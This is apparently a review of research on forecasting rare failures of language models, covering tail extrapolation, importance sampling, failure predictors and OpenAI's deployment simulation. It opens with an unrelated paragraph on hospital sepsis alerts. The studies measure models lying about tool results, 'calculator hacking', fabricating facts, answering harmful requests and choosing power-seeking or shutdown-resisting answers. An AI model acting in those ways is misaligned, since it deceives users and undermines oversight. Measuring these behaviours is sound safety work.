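Deaths are easier to study among hospital patients with sepsis. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2025) introduced automatic sepsis alerts to 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, in random order. The alerts used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts, after adjustment for differences between wards and periods.

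## Experiments on AI models: estimating failures too rare to see in testing

Researchers can measure how risky a single query is because they can run an AI model on it thousands of times, which would be impossible with a patient. This helps them use a test of thousands of queries to estimate the risk across the billions in daily use. By studying the riskiest queries in a test, they have forecast the risk among up to a thousand times as many queries. The forecasts can be much too low if users send a rare kind of dangerous query that the test does not include.

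### Measuring the risk of one query

A single reply reveals little about a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may each get a harmless reply even if one produces a harmful reply once in 20 attempts and the other once in a billion.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing one reply per request can miss many of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. Four of the models gave harmful answers to at most 1.6% of the requests when tested with one reply per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to between 18% and 74% of the requests when tested with 10,000 replies each.

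Grading errors could account for some of this increase. If an automated grader wrongly marks one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of safe requests will have at least one reply marked harmful after 10,000 replies. The grader in this study probably had a lower error rate, since for one of the models it marked no replies as harmful on 82% of the requests.

Researchers can also calculate an elicitation probability without sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a chosen sentence gives the exact probability of that sentence. This is quick, but it covers only one wording of a harmful answer. If a model gives each of a sentence's 20 tokens a probability of 50%, the sentence has a probability of about one in a million, even if the model is likely to give the same information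 in other words.

Sampling covers every wording but adds noise, which matters most for the highest estimates. Suppose 1,000 queries all have an elicitation probability of 1%, and a researcher samples 100 replies to each. The highest estimate will typically be 5% or 6%, so the researcher would see differences in risk that do not exist.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used a small test to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more queries. Their method has five steps:

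1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of every query in the test.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53 and 50% has a score of 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would score at least as high. In a test of M queries, the estimate for the i-th highest score is i ÷ (M + 1).
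4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(share) = a × ψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the score that one query in n would exceed.

Setting the share to 1 ÷ n and solving for the score gives the forecast, which can then be converted back to a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query has an elicitation probability of about 0.1% and the tenth riskiest has one of about 5 in a million. A line through points like these might have a = −4 and b = −14.6. The forecasts are then:

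| Number of queries (n) | Score, ψ(n) | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | −1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.35 | 2.1% |
| 100,000 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.20 | 30% |

No query in the test was likely to produce a harmful reply, but the forecast is that one query in a million would do so nearly a third of the time. This forecast depends heavily on the slope of the fitted line, which was estimated from only ten points. If the line still passed through the riskiest test query but had a slope of −3, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 23% instead of 11%. With a slope of −5, it would be 7%.

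The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen elicitation probability. In this example, about one query in 9.5 million would produce a harmful reply more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when every query gets a single reply. That chance can be high even if no query is especially risky. For example, it is 86% if 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 50,000.

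The straight-line fit is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the share of cases above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue informally that elicitation scores should follow this pattern, but the scores for a particular model and behaviour may not.

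### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries about each one, and Jones and colleagues measured how four Claude models responded, usually by the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared each forecast with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

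A second set of experiments used multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed misaligned behavior, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The researchers varied the system prompt, the developer's instructions that give an AI assistant its role, to find which prompts made misaligned answers most likely.

For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which treats all the scores as normally distributed. Its forecasts depend mostly on typical queries, whereas the straight line depends only on the ten riskiest. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is ten times too high or too low.

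| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that make a misaligned answer likelier than not | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The straight line did better on every measure, but its forecasts of the highest probability were still off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Large misses account for much of this error. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts improved with larger tests, and Anthropic reports that 86% were within a factor of ten when the researchers forecast from 900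 queries to 90,000.

The average error in probability was below 0.02, but many of the true probabilities were so small that a forecast of zero would also have been close. The direction of the errors is more informative. The straight line underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer needs to know. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted replies that contained a key piece of information, however the model worded it. Forecasts of the highest probability in a larger set of queries were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the test would stay the highest gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of about 3. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above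 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. This figure is a sensitivity, so it does not measure how often the method would raise a false alarm. Sampling noise also raised the highest values in both the tests and the larger sets, which could make the forecasts look better than they were.

Forecasts of misaligned answers had an average error of 0.05 in plain probability, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. When no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 and the advantage shrank.

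None of these experiments extrapolated more than three orders of magnitude beyond the number of queries tested. Going from a thousand queries to a billion would mean extrapolating over six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, because on a logarithmic scale the line only needs to be somewhat longer. This assumes that the line stays straight over a range that nobody has checked.

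### Why the forecasts can be too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates this method's error into several parts. One part raises the forecast on average, even when the tail is perfectly straight. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test queries as a one-in-1,001 query, but by chance it may be a one-in-10,000 query. On the logarithmic scale, the riskiest queries are on average rarer than the method assumes, so it tends to overestimate how quickly risk rises with rarity, which makes the forecast too high.

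They calculate this bias for a line through ten points and a forecast for ten times as many queries as were tested. In the worked example, it would add about 0.2 to the score. If the riskiest of 10,000 queries had an elicitation probability of 2.1%, a forecast with the average bias would be about 4%. Estimating the rarity of the top scores differently can remove the average bias, but not the random scatter.

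The forecast also assumes that the tail is straight. It is too high if scores level off among the rarest queries, because the straight line then runs above them, and too low if scores rise faster and faster.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test misses a whole group of high-risk queries. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to such a group. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while 100,000 queries in real use would include about ten. If the test contains none, all ten points on the line come from ordinary queries. Extending the line then forecasts the risk of the riskiest ordinary query, which could be far below the risk of the missed group. Fitting the line better cannot solve this, because the ordinary queries may contain no information about the others. Without assumptions about the group's risk, we can only use the test to put an upper bound on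 the group's share of queries, by the rule of three.

An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes over-prediction as typical and favourable for safety. The later version includes a less reassuring result from real conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, using 85,601 user messages marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They tested eleven models, the largest about 120 times the size of the smallest. With tests of 44 messages, the forecasts were too low for all eleven. At the number of messages where each model's forecast did worst, the highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

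These are small tests of one behaviour, and other forecasts in the same paper erred in both directions. Forecasts of the longest reply tended to be too high. For one model, forecasts of the offensive-word probability were too low on average with tests of 1,000 messages but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore cannot assume that the method will overestimate the risk.

### Training a model to make its failures predictable

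Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the AI model so that its risks can be forecast more accurately, instead of changing the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small part that serves as the test and a large part that represents real use. They use the small part to forecast the highest risks in the large part, then adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

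The danger of this objective is that a model can become more predictable by becoming riskier. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only the parts of the training signal that would lower a query's risk.

They tested the new training objective on a model instructed to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the queries were especially likely to make the model fail, so a test of 44 queries usually contained none of them, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the new objective cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, reducing the typical error from nearly two orders of magnitude to about a quarter of an order of magnitude. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk, and a correction applied to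 the forecast afterwards each cut the squared error by less than a factor of 6. In a simple navigation game, the new objective cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but training the agent only to play better did equally well.

The gain was smaller on the toxic user messages. A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of messages. Earlier attempts at training on these messages had ruined the models' ordinary replies.

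The method requires training examples of the rare group, which a developer cannot include without having seen that kind of query. Training against a risk measure can also make the measure less trustworthy, for instance if the model learns to reveal the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from the original model and from each trained version. The original revealed the password in 388 replies and the trained versions in none.

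### Importance sampling

Researchers can extend a line to forecast how risky the worst query will be. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this from estimating the probability of one particular rare event, which researchers often do with importance sampling.

Counting harmful replies is expensive when they are rare. At an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, a researcher needs about a million replies to see 100 harmful ones and estimate the probability to within about 10%. Importance sampling instead takes replies from an altered version of the model that misbehaves often, and gives each harmful reply a weight to correct for the alteration:

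estimate = (1 ÷ k) × Σ [probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model]

Here k is the number of sampled replies, and the sum covers only the harmful ones. Suppose the altered model gives harmful replies 20% of the time, and each of these replies is 2,000 times as likely as under the original model. Among 500 replies, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the original model's true rate of harmful replies. With 500 replies from the original model, the researcher would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

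Angell and colleagues applied this method to the same five models and 313 requests. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating rates of flattery and invented facts in replies to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of samples needed most where the behaviour was rarest.

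Ordinary sampling provides only a limited check on these estimates. If 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful replies. Some of the estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are too small for any practical amount of ordinary sampling to confirm.

Importance sampling also works well only if the altered model misbehaves in much the same ways as the original. If the original's harmful replies mostly take a form that the altered model seldom produces, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally much too high. To measure how serious this problem is, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, generated a billion replies from a small model, 50 million to each of 20 user messages. This gave them enough true examples of rare behaviours to compare with the output of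 altered models. Their 21 tasks used simple behaviours, such as including a swear word, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

None of the methods Xun and colleagues tested used little compute and also kept the replies close to the original model's. The alterations that used little compute produced the behaviour often, but the replies differed greatly from the original model's. Training on true examples gave more realistic replies, but it caught up with the low-compute methods only after about a million runs of the model. That many runs of the original model would already have produced about ten examples of a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The altered models with more realistic replies also gave more accurate importance-sampling estimates. These results come from a model far smaller than those in wide use, but in a few tests on models more than 30 times as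 large, the altered models' replies also matched the originals' poorly.

Another approach uses a series of mixtures of a model and a less safe version of it. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, measure the rate of harmful replies in the mixtures where it is high enough to count, then extend the trend to the original model. They tested whether this could separate requests that produced at least one harmful reply in 100,000 attempts from those that produced none, using only requests to which a small model had given no harmful reply in 100 attempts. Their method reached the same AUC as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies, and it outperformed importance sampling. This does not show that the estimated rates are accurate, because AUC measures only how well the method separates the two groups.

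### Rewording a query

A precise estimate for one query may be a poor guide to the probability for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The new wordings often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest wording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest wordings produced harmful replies after far fewer samples.

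Users will phrase the same request in thousands of ways, and the riskiest wordings may produce nearly all the harmful replies. A test with one wording per topic can therefore miss most of that topic's risk.

Angell and colleagues also used the 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among unseen queries. They put 30% in a test set and 70% in a set representing real use, and the forecasts closely matched the results. This was an easy check because the random split put wordings of practically every request in both sets, much as one soldier's surveys can fall into both training and test folds, and because the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set. The result shows that the method can forecast risk for new wordings of familiar requests, but new kinds of request may be harder.

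### The choice of queries and graders

All these estimates depend on where the queries come from. Pernice and Aranguri suggest the straight line in the Anthropic experiments may reflect how harmfulness varies among the queries in a data set more than how the model behaves in a given situation. If so, a line fitted to AI-written queries may have a different slope from one fitted to real users' messages, even for the same model.

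*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce very long and repetitive replies, which waste computing power. The method starts with random artificial queries, keeps the tenth with the most extreme replies, generates similar queries that do at least as badly, and repeats. After three rounds, the remaining queries represent the most extreme 0.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3,700 queries were enough to estimate that about 3 in 10,000 random queries would produce a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, whereas an ordinary sample of the same size would have found about one such reply.

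Eshra and colleagues then changed how they generated the random queries. For one open model, the estimated probability of such a long reply fell from 55% to 0.9%. For other models, the estimate rose in some cases and fell in others, by up to a factor of nearly 100. They therefore present their results as a way to compare models on the same queries, and warn against treating them as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

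A developer can allow for some difference between test queries and real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if real queries are at most r times as likely as test queries to exceed any high score, the developer can compensate by forecasting for r × n queries instead of n. In the worked example, if users were up to 100 times as likely as testers to send very risky queries, the forecast for 10,000 real queries would be 30% instead of 2.1%. But the developer cannot determine r from the test, and r may change after release as people learn which queries cause failures. Jones and colleagues leave such changes to future research. Angell and colleagues studied only single replies, so their estimates also leave out harm that develops over a long conversation.

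Researchers must also choose how to define a harmful reply. Searching for a fixed sentence misses other wordings, searching for a keyword can flag harmless replies, and an offensive first word is weak evidence about the rest of the answer. AI graders can judge whole replies, but Angell and colleagues warn that graders make mistakes and might not recognise harmful replies from a capable, misaligned model. If a grader overlooks one kind of harm entirely, sampling more replies will not reveal it, just as it would not reveal harm from a group of dangerous queries left out of the test.

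## Studies that predict which tasks an AI model will fail

A forecast of how risky the worst query in a million will be does not identify that query. To identify likely failures in advance, researchers train a second model to predict from a task's features whether an AI model will fail at it, much as hospitals rank patients by risk. The best general predictors have AUCs of about 0.84 on questions like those in their training data and about 0.75 on unfamiliar ones. But nearly all of them predict whether an answer will be wrong, and wrong answers can be thousands of times more common than the misbehaviour that most worries developers.

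### Training and scoring a predictor

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, in four steps:

1. They gave the language model 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and marked each answer right or wrong.
2. Another AI model rated every question on 18 scales, mostly from 0 to 5 or above, for demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science. A nineteenth number recorded how hard the answer was to guess.
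3. They trained a random forest to predict from these 19 numbers whether the language model would answer correctly.
4. They scored the forest on questions left out of its training.

All 19 numbers are baseline features, because they describe the question and not the language model's attempt at it. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained two predictors on the text of the questions. One was a random forest that used word embeddings, which represent word meanings as lists of numbers. The other was a small language model that they retrained to predict success.

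They tested all three predictors on randomly chosen questions, then on whole tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training. The table gives average AUCs, with the expected calibration error (ECE) in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate language models.

| Left out of training | Rated demands | Word embeddings | Retrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
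| Whole tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

The rated demands and the retrained language model discriminate equally well on random questions, so the AUC from ordinary cross-validation would give no reason to prefer either. The rated demands have a clear advantage only on unfamiliar benchmarks.

Even so, their AUC on unfamiliar benchmarks fell sharply for some language models. It dropped from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for the older GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues mainly blame gaps in the data. The twenty benchmarks covered few of the possible combinations of demands, and few of the questions were hard enough to challenge the best models.

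The word embeddings did worse than chance on unfamiliar benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.40 for GPT-4o. If Zhou and colleagues pooled scores from different benchmarks, the bias from pooling across folds may be one reason, because leaving out a hard benchmark makes the training questions easier on average. This bias would have lowered all three AUCs.

### PredictaBoard

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) report much weaker results in *PredictaBoard*. They used the text of questions to predict the success of 41 language models. With four kinds of embedding and three classifiers, they tested 492 combinations of model, embedding and classifier. They trained the predictors on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On other questions from the same benchmark, most AUCs were close to 0.5 and only a few were near 0.7.

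The mix of questions probably explains part of the gap between these results and the 0.81 that Zhou and colleagues reached with word embeddings. On a data set that combines easy and hard benchmarks, a predictor can do well by recognising which benchmark a question comes from, whereas within a single benchmark it has to tell the harder questions from the easier ones.

PredictaBoard also measures what share of questions a language model could answer while keeping its error rate below a limit, if it could refuse questions it was likely to get wrong. With a 20% limit, the best combinations of model and predictor could answer a fair share of MMLU-Pro. That limit is not very demanding, since the most accurate model was right 75% of the time without refusing anything. The share dropped sharply at a limit of 10%, and was close to zero for every combination at limits stricter than 5%. The shares were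 even lower when Pacchiardi and colleagues applied the same predictors to an unfamiliar benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

### New tasks and new models

For AI agents that write and repair software, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

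They estimated the difficulty of new tasks from features such as the problem description, the tests a solution must pass and a correct solution. They also split each agent's ability into one part for its language model and one for its scaffold, the software through which the model uses tools. The baselines in the table are simple averages, such as the agent's success rate on other tasks or other agents' success rate on the task.

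| What was new | AUC | Baseline AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from a familiar benchmark | 0.76–0.84 | 0.66–0.73 |
| A whole benchmark | 0.67–0.74 | 0.57–0.64 |
| A combination of language model and scaffold | 0.92–0.93 | 0.84–0.85 |

The AUCs in the first row are somewhat higher than a user could expect, because the predictions used the correct solution, which someone with an unsolved problem does not have. On one benchmark of real software bugs, the AUC fell from 0.845 to 0.786 when the predictions used only the problem description.

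Ge and colleagues tested only combinations whose language model and scaffold had each appeared separately in the training data, so the last row does not show that the method works for newly released models. They state that it cannot handle an entirely new model or scaffold. A new model must first attempt some tasks so that researchers can estimate its ability. The predictors that Zhou and colleagues and Pacchiardi and colleagues trained for individual models also require the new model's own results.

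When other models have already attempted a task, their results can help predict whether another model will fail it. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) scored each of 500 software problems by the share of 16 models that failed it. These scores predicted failures by seven other models with an AUC of 0.92. But no such record exists for a request that a user has just written. Past results may also be less useful for predicting misbehaviour than for predicting wrong answers, because developers train new releases to avoid the failures they found in old ones.

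### What a high AUC can hide

These AUCs are based on pairs of failed and successful runs that may differ in model, benchmark or task, so a predictor can rank many pairs correctly with little information about individual tasks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows this with results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715, because the agents differed in ability. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although these estimates cannot rank tasks within a benchmark.

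They then tested how well features available before a run could rank tasks within each benchmark. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one, was 0.40 on familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on unseen ones. *Messier* (2026) found a similar gap across 9,299 tasks, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 for task difficulty overall but 0.26 within benchmarks.

A predictor can also have a high AUC across tasks without being able to tell which runs of the same task will fail. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that attempted two software tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. If a predictor gives every run its task's failure rate, its AUC is 0.90 across all 20 runs but exactly 0.5 within each task. In the larger data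 sets they studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs of failed and successful runs used to calculate the AUC came from different tasks or different models. Among runs of the same task by the same model, monitors that read the first few steps of a run had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.55.

Across 80,036 runs by three language models in the same study, predicting whether a run would fail from the failure rate of the model's other runs on that task gave an AUC of 0.945. Predicting it from only the problem description and the name of the software project gave 0.598. These features miss much of the information about difficulty, so better ones could improve the forecasts a great deal.

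The accuracy of any forecast made before a run is still limited, because outcomes vary when the same model repeats the same task. Shi and Assunção analysed repeated runs by two older models and found that differences between tasks accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes. Another 42% was variation between runs of the same model on the same task, which features measured in advance cannot predict.

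### From wrong answers to rare misbehaviour

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe the version of the general-scales study published in *Nature* as "purely focused on capabilities" and leave safety to future work. PredictaBoard also covers only correct answers so far. One attempt to predict harm, *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), trains a logistic regression on a language model's internal activity just before the model starts to reply, to estimate the probability that the prompt will draw a harmful reply.

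To see what a good AUC would mean for a rare harm, suppose that a predictor ranks runs by their risk of misbehaviour with an AUC of 0.84, the same as Zhou and colleagues' predictors achieve on familiar questions. Suppose also that misbehaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, that the developer flags 1% of harmless runs, and that the scores are normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and harmless runs.

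A million runs would include 100 cases of misbehaviour. The predictor would flag about 18 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless runs, so its positive predictive value (PPV) would be 0.18%, or about one true case in every 560 flagged runs. With the AUC of 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks, the PPV would be about 0.09%. For a model that answers 30% of questions wrongly, an AUC of 0.84 and the same false-positive rate would give a PPV of 88%.

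A PPV of 0.18% could still be useful. Checking runs at random would take about 10,000 checks to find one case of misbehaviour, and the predictor cuts that number by a factor of about 18, although it would leave the other 82 cases unflagged.

Misbehaviour may be harder to predict than wrong answers. A question's difficulty helps explain why a model answers it wrongly, but may have little to do with whether the model deceives a user. Rare misbehaviour also provides far fewer examples for training a predictor. If it occurred once in 10,000 cases, the 16,108 questions in the general-scales study would yield one or two examples. An ECE of 0.01 is excellent when models often answer wrongly, but it would be 100 times the rate of this misbehaviour.

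### Replies, tasks and releases

How much evidence a study provides depends on what counts as one case. If a developer wants to know how often a model misbehaves on a fixed set of queries, each reply can count as a case. If the developer wants to know about new queries, the number of different queries matters more than the number of replies. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), for example, has models predict how harmful their own replies will be. Each model makes 350 predictions, but on only 35 different questions, each run ten times.

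Forecasting how often a future model will misbehave requires data from many past releases. Suppose a developer has measured one kind of misbehaviour in a million replies from each of five releases. With about 100 cases per release, each rate has a standard error of about 10%. But if the rates typically differ between releases by a factor of three (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), a 95% interval for the next release would run from about 1/28 of the typical rate to 28 times it. With 20 past releases, the factor would be about 10 instead of 28. Collecting a billion replies from each release instead of a million would hardly change either factor.

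This calculation treats releases as independent draws from one normal distribution of log-rates. Real releases from one developer share data and training methods, which may make the next one easier to predict until the developer changes the method. A developer can avoid some of the uncertainty by testing the new model directly. But to know how far to trust these tests, the developer has to compare earlier tests with what happened after release, and each release provides only one comparison for each kind of misbehaviour.

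Cross-validation should therefore use folds grouped by whatever will be new when people use the predictor:

| Question | Keep together in one fold |
|---|---|
| Will this model fail on new questions of a familiar kind? | All runs and rewordings of a question |
| Will it fail on an unfamiliar kind of task? | All tasks in a family, or a whole benchmark |
| Will a new release fail on familiar tasks? | All runs by a model and its close relatives |
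| Will a new release fail on unfamiliar tasks? | Test on a model family and a task family that are both absent from training |

For new releases, training the predictor on older models and testing it on later ones is better still, since a real forecast can use only past data. To test whether a predictor can tell which particular runs will fail, researchers should also calculate the AUC within each task and model. Even with correctly grouped folds, a predictor that only distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones gets a high overall AUC.

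To compute confidence intervals, researchers should use the same grouping and resample whole benchmarks or model families instead of single replies. By this count, Zhou and colleagues' AUC of 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks is based on 20 cases, and Ge and colleagues tested their method on only two unfamiliar benchmarks.

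## Forecasts checked against deployed AI systems

OpenAI has compared forecast and real rates of misbehaviour for three releases in its GPT-5 series, and the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. But for the latest model it tested, using the previous model's rates as the forecast would have been about as accurate. In the summer of 2026, developers and government testers disclosed that AI models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests, with little warning from earlier tests.

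### The five steps of deployment simulation

The method that Williams and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of messages from users' recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the graders' instructions for every kind of misbehaviour, old and new, and count the replies that match. The share of matching replies is the forecast.
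5. After release, apply the same graders to real replies and compare.

The sample represents ordinary use, so the forecast doesn't require extrapolating from the riskiest queries. It does depend on people using the new model much as they used the old one.

The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven, such as harassment and help with violent crime, concern harmful content or vulnerable users. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

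The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the fairest test. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence because the team made them retrospectively.

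### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

Knowing whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common helps in deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI usually tests for this with "challenging prompts", real messages that made earlier models misbehave. The prompts cover nine of the categories, so there were 27 changes to predict across three releases.

In 13 of the 27, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of these (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so they predicted no change and were counted as wrong. Without extremism, the scores are 9 of 10 and 7 of 10. Across all 27, including small changes, they are 20 and 16.

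Simulation therefore seems better at predicting direction, but the evidence is limited, and some of the changes involve very few cases. For example, GPT-5.1's rate for extremism was 2 per 100,000 replies, or about four replies in 200,000 conversations.

### A high correlation with no gain over last release's rates

Predicting the rates themselves is harder. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The table shows GPT-5.4's rates for six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

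| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts are impressive. For example, the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But Williams and colleagues had also registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat a simple baseline, which assumes that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If chance alone decided which forecast did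 better in each category, the simulation would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time (p = 0.66).

The correlation can be high despite this result because rates differ so much between categories. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000, a factor of nearly 150, while most categories changed by less than a factor of two between releases. Any forecast that puts fabricated facts near the top and extremism near the bottom will therefore correlate strongly with the real rates. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, and the median error is about the same for both, roughly a factor of 1.5. A correlation on the log scale also ignores any constant multiplicative error. Forecasts that were all exactly ten times too low would still have a correlation of 1, much as dividing every predicted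 risk by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged.

The comparison with the baseline is fragile because a few common categories dominate the score. If the fabricated-facts category were excluded, the simulation would have scored better than the baseline. An early version of the analysis had a p-value of 0.20, but it used a mistyped figure for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts (74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7). Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.66. The study found no advantage for the simulation, but 20 categories are too few to show that the two methods are equally good.

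Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because the baseline forecasts no change and so must be wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Before release, a developer does not know which categories these will be, only where the simulation predicts a large change. In the categories where the simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer than the baseline to the outcome only about half the time.

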